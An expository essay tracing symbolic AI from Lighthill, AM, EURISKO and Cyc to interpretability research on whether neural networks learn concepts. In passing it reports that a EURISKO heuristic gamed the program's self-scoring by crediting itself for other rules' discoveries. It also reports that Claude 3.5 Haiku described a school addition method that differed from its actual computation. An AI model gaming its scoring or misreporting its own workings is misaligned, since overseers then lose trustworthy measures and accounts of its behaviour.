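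John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, the main programming language of early AI, thought that Lighthill had missed the harder problem. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the usual purpose of a heuristic is to reduce it. But they did not know how to represent knowledge of the world in a program, and McCarthy expected little progress on automatic learning until they did. Any problem solver, human or machine, must also pick out the relevant information from all its past experience. McCarthy conceded that the inventors of some general schemes, including the General Problem Solver, had wrongly believed that any knowledge would fit their scheme and had published forecasts on that basis.

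Exponential growth does not always prevent search from succeeding, as chess shows. Newell and Simon considered brute-force search an unpromising route to good chess, and McCarthy lost a £250 bet that programs would improve substantially by 1978. But in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to about 200 million positions per second with the help of hand-tuned chess knowledge. Looking ahead a limited number of moves was enough to win, and hardware eventually became fast enough to do it. The rules of chess also determine in advance which facts matter, which is not true of most everyday problems.

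### Microworlds

Between about 1965 and 1975, researchers at MIT tried to get around the shortage of knowledge by writing programs for microworlds, artificial domains so small that a programmer could describe everything in them. The best known, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, obeyed typed English commands about colored blocks on a simulated table. It could work out what a pronoun referred to and move one block out of the way to reach another, because it had a complete description of the objects on the table and everything that could happen to them.

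According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, researchers hoped to make the microworlds gradually more realistic and then combine them until they approached an understanding of the real world. Combining whole domains in this way did not work. They blamed the failure on confusing a universe, which is a set of interrelated facts, with a world, which is an organized body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. A world, such as business or the theater, makes sense only against the background of ordinary human life. On their view, the theater is an elaboration of the everyday world and cannot serve as one of its building blocks.

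Suppose one program describes the theater, with its seats, tickets and actors, and another describes crime. A program that simply merges the two descriptions contains the rule that witnesses to a stabbing should call the police. It also needs an exception for when one actor stabs another on stage, but the rule should still apply if the knife turns out to be real or the victim is in the audience. Programmers can add each exception, but the exceptions depend on what plays are for and how people behave at them, which neither description includes.

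Marvin Minsky, who had co-led the microworld research, proposed in 1973 to package such knowledge in frames. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and includes default details that the program assumes unless it has information to the contrary. The programmer doesn't have to state these details every time, but the program still has to decide which frame applies. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that frames and similar structures did not solve the problem, and that Winograd lost faith in AI. He had come to stress how hard it is to formalize the background that determines which goals and strategies are relevant.

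In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that common sense may not consist of facts. A child who plays with water and sand for several years may learn to recognize typical cases and respond to them without acquiring any theory of liquids and solids. If so, adding facts would never be enough, and a system that learns from many cases would have a better chance. But at the time, microworlds might also have failed simply because nobody had yet written down nearly enough facts.

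In a 1969 book, Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote that perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, did well on very simple problems but that their performance fell rapidly as the tasks got harder. Most researchers then gave up on neural networks. But the book's proofs that functions such as parity were out of practical reach applied only to networks without a trainable layer between input and output. The critics had described the existing systems accurately but misjudged what the same kind of component could do in a better design. Anyone who judges logic-based AI by the systems that stalled could be making the same mistake.

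### A program that combined concepts

AM (Automated Mathematician), built by Stanford doctoral student Douglas Lenat, is the symbolic program that comes closest to the argument from composition. It made new concepts out of old ones, then built more from those. Lenat (1976) presented it as an approach to mathematical discovery by heuristic search. AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics, but no numbers or arithmetic.

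Each concept was a record with up to 25 slots, for things such as its definition, its examples, its generalizations and a score for how interesting it was. AM kept a list of tasks called the agenda and repeated a short cycle:

1. AM chose the task with the highest priority, such as "find examples of this concept". Every task came with reasons for doing it, and stronger reasons gave it a higher priority.
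2. It looked for heuristics whose conditions matched the task.
3. The matching heuristics filled in slots, created new concepts or added new tasks to the agenda, along with reasons for them.

One heuristic was to generalize a concept if AM had found very few examples of it, since a less restrictive version might be more interesting. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers, as well as the theorem that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

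In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) rebuilt part of AM and traced how it reached its best-known results. AM first loosened a test for whether two lists are equal into a test for whether they have the same length. Another heuristic, CANONIZE, then produced a standard form that made all lists of the same length identical, by replacing every element with the symbol T. The list T, T, T can then represent three, and operations on these lists become arithmetic.

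AM reached prime numbers through a heuristic that if some but not most examples of one concept are also examples of another, it should create a concept for the overlap. Some factorizations were pairs, so AM defined the set of those pairs and examined which numbers had factorizations in it, which led to the primes. It later restricted addition to primes and found that the sums were the even numbers. This led it to conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had discussed in 1742.

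However, people contributed to these discoveries. AM gave new concepts meaningless labels, and Lenat renamed the ones he recognized during the run. Haase points out that AM had produced only lists of identical symbols, and that Lenat connected them with numbers by calling them "Numbers".

### Why AM ran dry

AM could create an enormous number of new concepts by combining existing ones. If every pair of its 115 initial concepts produced one new concept, the first round would add 6,555. A second round, using the results of the first, would bring the total to about 22 million, and a third to about 250 trillion. Almost all of them would be worthless, so AM relied on its heuristics to choose among them. After its early successes it drifted into trivial arithmetic, and eventually no task on its agenda had a priority above 200, the threshold for a task to count as worth doing.

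Lenat explained this with a rough count. Each interesting discovery had used about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The two figures cancel, so the number of interesting discoveries was roughly equal to the number of heuristics. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and the heuristics that suited sets worked poorly in number theory. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's main limitation was its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

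Haase found a more specific fault. A discovery program can keep going only if the concepts it produces can serve as inputs to the same process. AM could in principle combine concepts without limit, but it used its most productive method, CANONIZE, successfully only once. CANONIZE recognized a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements. The numbers it produced had no internal structure of that kind, so it had nothing further to work on.

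Lenat had expected that AM could discover heuristics in the same way as mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown explained why this failed and, in doing so, why AM had worked at all. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and often made new concepts by changing the code. The test for equal lists, for example, amounts to this:

- Two lists are equal if both are empty.
- Otherwise, they are equal if their first elements are equal and the remaining lists are equal.

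Deleting the condition about first elements gives a test for equal length, which led AM to numbers. Lisp is so closely tied to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp function often produces another meaningful function. A heuristic takes much more code, and small changes to it almost always produce nonsense. AM's success therefore depended on a fortunate match between Lisp and mathematics. Similarly, gradient descent could train logic gates only after researchers had made the effects of small changes gradual.

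Ritchie and Hanna (1984) doubted that anyone could tell why Lenat's program AM worked. They used it to illustrate a wider problem in AI, that researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. Some of AM's published rules relied on undefined terms such as "frequently", and Lenat had not released the code. Lenat and Brown attributed most of the objections to misreading, but admitted some inconsistencies and agreed that Lenat should have provided the code. They also acknowledged that apparently trivial routines, such as the one for judging whether two concepts were similar, contained a lot of hidden mathematical knowledge. The figure of 250 heuristics therefore understates, by an unknown amount, how much knowledge Lenat put into AM.

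### Heuristics that make heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts that it could modify. He designed a new language for it in which small changes to a heuristic usually produced another sensible heuristic. EURISKO designed some new circuit elements for chips, but its most famous achievement was in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships. Each ship had about 50 parameters with around ten values each, so there were roughly 10^50 possible designs.

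Most players built about 20 large ships. EURISKO tested fleets in simulated battles and arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small weapons. It won in 1981 and, after the organizers changed the rules, won again in 1982. One heuristic it discovered was that the best value for a design parameter is often close to an extreme but not at it.

The science journalist George Johnson wrote that EURISKO designed the winning fleet according to principles it had discovered itself, with some help from its inventor, Lenat. He removed bad heuristics every morning and estimated his own share of the victory at 60%. The runner-up in 1981 had designed a similar fleet without EURISKO. The program's scoring of its own ideas was also fragile. One new heuristic quickly earned nearly the highest possible score because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever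 another rule produced something valuable.

EURISKO eventually stopped making useful discoveries too. It had a limited set of rules for creating heuristics, and they stopped yielding anything useful after a dozen or so uses. Adding another level of rules above them would have multiplied the number of discoveries without making the process self-sustaining. Lenat concluded that people avoid this problem because they can draw analogies from vast common knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of fighting an infection by encircling it. Somebody would have to give a program that knowledge before it could learn on its own.

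### Cyc

In 1984, Lenat began Cyc, the closest thing symbolic AI has to a scaling experiment. The plan was to write down common sense by hand as logical statements, called assertions, until Cyc could understand ordinary text. Cyc would then learn by reading and, once it had caught up with human knowledge, run its own experiments.

The Cyc team first encoded encyclopedia articles, then realized that the system needed the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it. One early goal was for the system to understand a statement that Napoleon died in 1821 and Wellington was saddened. A reader needs to know that the two men were enemies, that Wellington was still alive and would have heard the news, and that people sometimes mourn a respected opponent. Encoding one rule took about 80 minutes, including testing.

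Forecasts of when Cyc would start to learn by itself kept moving:

| Date | Forecast | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 articles by 1993, for about 150 person-years of work | The team changed its approach, and had about 1 million assertions in 1995 |
| About 1991 | Learning mainly by reading from 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts | 1.5 million assertions in 2001, still mostly entered by people |
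| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

In his 1995 progress report, *CYC*, Lenat put the work up to then at about 100 person-years. In *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Liu gives the eventual totals as about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The project took around 13 times the labor originally planned and never reached the promised stage of learning independently.

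Reasoning with the assertions was also difficult. Cyc's most general inference program could in principle use any of them, but it was too slow for most questions. The team added specialized programs that handled particular kinds of question quickly, and eventually had more than 1,100. By 2010 they had turned off the general program because Cyc ran faster without it.

Lenat did not think Cyc had failed. When his company turned to commercial work, he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), and said most of what remained to add belonged to special fields such as finance or cancer medicine. One customer, the Cleveland Clinic, used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies, and Cyc explained each choice with a chain of logical reasoning. Lenat later said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used for the clinic's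 questions had been there before the project started. If that figure is right, general knowledge carried over to a new field, as he had predicted. But translating doctors' questions into database searches is a much more limited ability than learning by reading.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Wolfram, who also spent decades making knowledge computable, saw Cyc as a magnificent experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic.

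Cyc was also an experiment with hardly any published measurements. Cycorp, Lenat's company, never reported results on public benchmarks. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. Liu charted the number of assertions, which doubled about every six years, but that measures what people put into Cyc. No comparable chart shows how its ability changed as it grew. "Logic did not scale" is therefore a fair description of missed goals, but the evidence for it is much weaker than tests on increasingly large systems would have provided.

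### Three separate obstacles

These programs ran into three obstacles, and removing one would have left the others in place. One was the number of combinations a program had to search through. A computer of unlimited speed would remove that obstacle, but it would not have stopped an early version of Cyc from concluding that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. Cyc had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, and nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

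That mistake came from entering knowledge by hand. People who write down common sense leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, and they usually discover the gap only when the program gets something wrong. AM and EURISKO stalled partly for the same reason, since both depended on a person for their best heuristics.

Even if every missing fact were supplied, the program would still have to decide which facts are relevant. If a question requires five particular assertions out of 30 million, there are about 2 × 10^35 possible sets of five. If the program can first narrow the field to the 50 most relevant assertions, about two million sets remain. Judging relevance well therefore reduces the amount of searching, but faster search would not remove the need for it. In the example of the stabbing in the theater, a fast program could easily conclude both that a witness should call the police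 and that the audience should stay seated, but it would still need to recognize which conclusion fits the situation. Cyc divided its assertions into contexts for this purpose and had more than 20,000 contexts by 2010, but a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

Learning from data mainly removes the need to enter knowledge by hand. It might also reduce the other two obstacles, if a network learns which possibilities are worth considering and which facts matter. But McCarthy expected every kind of problem solver to face the problem of relevance, and symbolic AI's failure to solve it does not show that networks can. Showing that would require evidence that networks pick out what is relevant in unfamiliar situations.

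### Where logic did scale

Composition has worked at a very large scale in chip design. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and by 2024 Nvidia was making a processor with 208 billion. Engineers build adders from gates and arithmetic units from adders, and software turns a description of what a circuit should do into an arrangement of gates. This works because an AND gate follows the same rule wherever it is, so a designer can test an adder once and use it in a thousand places. The meaning of a stabbing, by contrast, depends on whether it happens on a street or in a play.

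Search has also improved enormously. A satisfiability solver looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions true together. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations of true and false, yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial problems with more than a million variables, partly because they learn from dead ends. Suppose the conditions include "A or B", "if A then C" and "if A then not C". If the solver tries making A true, C has to be both true and false. The solver records that A must be false, which eliminates half of all the combinations and means that B must be true. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah made this kind of learning central to their solver in 1996, and chip makers now use such solvers to look for design errors.

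The explosion still occurs. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning behind most of these solvers needs exponentially many steps to show that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only *n* holes. A child can see the answer immediately. Solvers do well on many industrial problems because they can exploit the structure of those problems, but they can fail on a much smaller problem that lacks such structure.

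Proof checkers avoid most of the search because a person supplies the proof. The person writes it in a formal language, and the checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones, so a proof with twice as many steps of similar difficulty takes about twice as long to check. Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof in 2005 that four colors are enough for any flat map, and by 2025 the main library for the proof language Lean contained more than 200,000 theorems. Later proofs can build on each of these theorems, and mathematicians, and increasingly language models, choose which ones are interesting or relevant.

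## What a learned concept is and whether networks have them

A programmer decided what the symbol for bronze meant in Cyc, but nobody decides what the units inside a neural network mean. To find out whether a network has concepts, researchers have to look for them. Premise 1 of the argument from composition assumes that networks have concepts.

### Percepts and concepts

Constantin's doubts about premise 1 started from logic. To use a statement such as "all men are mortal", a system has to determine what counts as a man, and its answer has to stay the same when the data arrive in another form, such as when a figure is moved or the picture's resolution changes. Suppose the data are grayscale pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and the system groups pictures whose 4,096 pixel values are close together. Constantin called such a group a percept. Moving a thin figure a few pixels to the side leaves almost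 no overlap between its old and new dark pixels, so by this measure the moved figure is about as far from the original as a drawing of something else. Doubling the resolution creates a further problem, because there is no obvious distance between a list of 16,384 numbers and a list of 4,096.

Constantin did not think anyone knew how to give a program concepts of this kind, and she doubted that networks would develop them on their own. She thought image networks succeeded partly because people already understood a good deal about vision and had built that knowledge into the layout of the units.

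An early respondent said that Constantin's claim needed observable consequences. If networks can form only percepts, there should be tasks that no network can do, and a critic should name them in advance. The respondent also listed results that would have been surprising if she were right. One came from a network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable, although the network was trained without labels for this. Another participant argued that the tone of a review helps predict its next words, so the network had learned a concept suited to its task, and it would be luck if the concept proved useful for anything else.

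### Invented names

In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised a different difficulty, which is that people can describe any unit in a trained network as a feature detector if they are free to invent the feature. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 2, −1 and 1, and turns on when the weighted sum is above 1. It turns on only for the patterns 100, 101 and 111. English has no word for this set, but anyone can call its members "zorps" and say that the network contains a zorp detector. They can then describe units in the next layer as detecting patterns of zorps and other invented things.

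Further training may also change what a unit detects. If one more training step raises the first weight from 2 to 2.5, the unit also turns on for the input 110. It now responds whenever the first input is 1, so it is no longer a zorp detector. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that the features people find in a network need not capture any lasting structure of the subject the network has learned.

Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on family relationships. Some of its units roughly matched features people notice in families, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing recognizable. When training started from certain other random weights, the network seemed to learn the same relationships without any obvious use of these features.

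### Three tests

These objections suggest three tests of increasing strength:

1. The reading test: people can work out a property of the input from the network's activity, including for inputs they did not use to find the connection.
2. The intervention test: changing the activity changes the network's behavior in the way that the proposed meaning predicts.
3. The transfer test: the network uses the feature correctly in unfamiliar settings, including ones where the same thing looks quite different.

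Something that passes the reading test is a feature, but it counts as a learned concept only if it also passes the transfer test. The intervention test comes between the two because a network may contain information it never uses.

The sentiment unit in OpenAI's review network passed the reading test, since it alone could sort film reviews into favorable and unfavorable with about 92% accuracy. It also passed the intervention test. When the researchers held the unit at a high value while the network wrote text, the network produced glowing reviews, and at a low value it produced complaints. The evidence on transfer was weak, because the network had trained on product reviews and the test used film reviews, which are similar.

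Inventing a name doesn't help a unit pass these tests if researchers have to choose the name first. "Zorp" fits the unit perfectly only because somebody defined it by listing the patterns the unit responds to. "Favorable review" already had a meaning, so it could have failed to predict how the unit would behave on films. Experiments can also address the worry about further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared language models before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose. It found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons (units inside the network) had already acquired. This does not rule out the kind of change that Dreyfus and Dreyfus described, but it suggests that further training need not disrupt everything a network has learned.

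The reading test is the easiest to pass by accident. A common method is to train a probe, a simple formula for estimating some property from the activity of many units. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites a 2021 study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. They found many, and showed when in training and in which layers each appeared. But a flexible enough probe can itself calculate a property that the network does not represent in any useful way.

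*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several methods for interpreting neural networks, including probes and even some that intervene on the network, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Researchers should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained network, and believe a result only if the trained network does clearly better.

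### More features than units

The car detector that Olah and colleagues traced in 2020, which combined wheels and windows, was among the first features for which researchers could explain the wiring as well as the response. Besides the circuits for AND, OR and XOR, they found that the network detected dog heads by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. One circuit, which bears on Constantin's distinction, had separate detectors for dog heads facing left and facing right, and a later unit that responded to either. Those two kinds of picture have few pixels in common, so the later unit did more than group similar images. But the network had been trained on many dogs facing both ways, and photographs of familiar kinds are a weak test of transfer.

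Other units in the same network were harder to understand, and the best known responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. By 2023 many researchers had decided that single neurons were the wrong thing to study, and Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons.

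To separate the patterns, researchers use a method that Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* introduces as dictionary learning. The activity of a layer is a list of numbers, *x*. The method looks for a large collection of fixed patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, such that a few of them add up to almost any *x* the network produces:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here a₁ is how strongly the first feature is present, and most of the *a*'s should be zero. A second, smaller program learns the patterns by gradient descent, which reduces the error in reconstructing *x* plus a penalty for the sum of the *a*'s. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) could be described as 3 of the first pattern plus 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7, or as 5 of the third, with a penalty of 5. The lower penalty favors the third pattern, so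 two units can represent three features. To intervene, a researcher adds some multiple of a pattern to the activity, or subtracts it, while the network is running.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had built the dictionary from text alone. When they turned the feature up far beyond its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This feature passes the reading and intervention tests, and it covers inputs that look nothing alike, which is what Constantin asked of a concept.

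### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how one affects another. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a modified dictionary of about 30 million features that uses each layer's input to predict what that layer and later ones will add. This let them calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one, and diagram these contributions from the prompt's words to the answer.

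One prompt in the resulting study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate others that promoted the answer "Austin". The model also used a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin, as it would if it had memorized that the two go together.

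The researchers tested this account by replacing the Texas features with ones recorded from prompts about other places. The model answered "Sacramento" with California's features, "Atlanta" with Georgia's, and "Constantinople" with the Byzantine Empire's. This is strong evidence on the intervention test, because we would expect these answers if the model used the proposed two steps, but not if it relied on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

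Other researchers have since found the same two steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from another company. *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar circuitry there, though in both cases people had to interpret the diagrams by hand.

The evidence most relevant to Constantin's distinction comes from an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model used similar circuits for all three. The researchers could change the operation from antonym to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer, each without disturbing the other two. The English and Chinese prompts share no characters, so the common features cannot depend on how the words look. But the model had been trained on a great deal of text in all three languages, so a stricter test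 of transfer would use a form of writing that was not in its training data.

### Adding 36 and 59

The evidence from addition is more mixed. At school, people learn to add the last digits, carry if necessary and move left. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 in two ways at once. One estimated that the answer was in the low-to-middle nineties. The other used features that act like entries in a table, including one that was active when the last digits were 6 and 9 and promoted answers ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method.

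This table entry passed a fair test of transfer, even though a table entry sounds like the opposite of a concept. The same feature was active in a list of journal citations, where the model had to predict the year of a volume. Volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960 came out in 1995, so predicting that year requires adding 36 to 1959, although the citation contains no explicit addition problem. The feature covers only one pair of digits, but the model can use it in very different kinds of text.

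Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in other language models and described what they found as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, they accounted for most of the model's arithmetic with about 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each of the relevant layers. They matched about 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between about 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to the remainder after division by a small number. The right answer got the highest score because many partial rules each raised its score a little. No neuron or group of neurons carried out a general procedure.

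These rules pass the reading test, and the researchers confirmed that the model depended on them by switching neurons off. But the rules count against premise 1 because they transfer poorly. The carrying procedure works for numbers of any length, while a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions. If the model has a concept of addition, it seems to consist of many special cases. It is less clear whether that disqualifies it as a concept. People also know that 6 and 9 make 15 without calculating it, but they can use a procedure for sums they haven't memorized. Models can do this too when they write out the steps, so the finding applies mainly to answers they give without doing so.

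### Single neurons again

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the car-and-cat neuron, argued that the field had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable after all. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes the neuron was responding to a V shape common to cats and cars.

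The more important correction is to the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah saw a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed the network was storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later layer retrieves it, and attributes much of the confusion in the last layers to flaws in the network's design. With design improvements that engineers have since adopted, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in a large one different neurons covered different kinds.

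Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, and a neuron may do something different in each. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures, which depend on how weak a response one counts and what one regards as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as an ordinary extension to a related pattern. A skeptic could say that calling this one job comes close to inventing a name after seeing the patterns.

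In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a later and more technical study from the same company, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions of neurons can predict when those neurons will be active. This answers part of the objection about invented names. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than dictionary features.

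In November, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's (2026) *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study of what each neuron does to the model's output as well as what activates it. Every neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap translated that list into words with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would, on average, alter the words that come later. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

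Whether a neuron represents one concept depends heavily on what counts as one, as an example from Shone and Dunlap shows. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. It makes the same contribution each time, so by this measure it represents one concept. But that contribution is only a name, which tells us very little about the evangelist or the program. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A model's knowledge of the evangelist would then be spread over many neurons, each of which can be interpreted.

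### How much remains unexplained

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. The same summary quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know the main function of each neuron and still be far from knowing how the neurons in a billion-weight model work together to write a program.

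Each prediction also takes more explaining in a larger model, even if the individual parts are as clear as Cammarata believes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how few neurons a model can keep on each word, or piece of a word, before its predictions get noticeably worse. Across 23 models, the larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

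The tracing method also has gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers replace the relevant parts of a model with its cross-layer transcoder, the top prediction matches the original model's on only about half of prompts. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example is one of the successes, which researchers naturally choose to publish.

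The teams that did much of this work have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's group turned away from full reverse-engineering in 2025 (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, toward safety research likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. Premise 1 can be supported without a complete account because it requires only that networks have learned concepts, and a few dozen well-tested examples are enough to show that they have some. But these examples can't show that the unexplained parts of a network also consist of concepts, and anyone who infers general intelligence from the way networks combine concepts is making a claim about those parts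 too.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can make excellent predictions without having the concept that a person would use to make them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on simulated planets orbiting stars. It learned to predict where a planet would go next almost perfectly. A physicist would do this with Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance:

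F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on the planet. If it already represented force internally, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the rest right, but its answers were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The formulas that best described the network's answers made no physical sense. They differed from one group of solar systems to the next, and some left out distance altogether.

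The network failed this transfer test, but that doesn't show that networks of this type can't learn the law. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) made three fairly simple changes to the training on a similar problem. They had the network predict positions as continuous quantities, added noise to its inputs, and limited how far back it could look. A network that could look far back learned to fit ellipses, which is roughly what Johannes Kepler did before Newton. A network given only the last few positions could not fit a whole curve, and it developed internal quantities that matched Newtonian forces. As with the logic gate circuits, the components stayed much the same and the training conditions determined what they learned. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were hoping to find, which would not be possible with an undiscovered law.

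### Two networks that draw the same skull

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether two networks with identical outputs could differ internally. They used small networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its color, so each network represents one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from random variations, and one of these networks drew a skull. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull.

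Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that had no simple description. Kumar and colleagues call this second network's representation fractured, because it computed the two sides of a symmetrical face separately, and entangled, because one weight affected several unrelated parts. They suspect that large networks have the same problem and that it makes them worse at generalizing and at learning new things.

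The experiment is relevant to the intervention test because both networks draw their one picture perfectly, so their outputs could not have revealed the difference between them. It is unclear how far the finding extends. The second network was trained on a single picture of a skull, which contains no information about how mouths move. The Picbreeder network descended from a long line of other pictures, which people had selected because they looked like something. A language model's training data are much more like the Picbreeder network's history, since they include millions of sentences in which mouths open and close. The orderly swaps of Texas for California also show that at least some of a language model's representations are not fractured. The suspicion that large networks have fractured representations remains a hypothesis, which Kumar and colleagues supported mainly with individual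 examples.

### Correct definitions and wrong use

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested concepts through the behavior of language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked about this, it correctly said the word was wrong.

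After correctly defining a concept, models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example and 40% when they had to edit one. When they had to judge whether something was an example, a little over a quarter of their answers were wrong, a score of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Almost anyone who can define a rhyme scheme can recognize one, so a definition is a reasonable exam question for a person. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it is a poor question for a model, because a model may misunderstand in ways that people don't.

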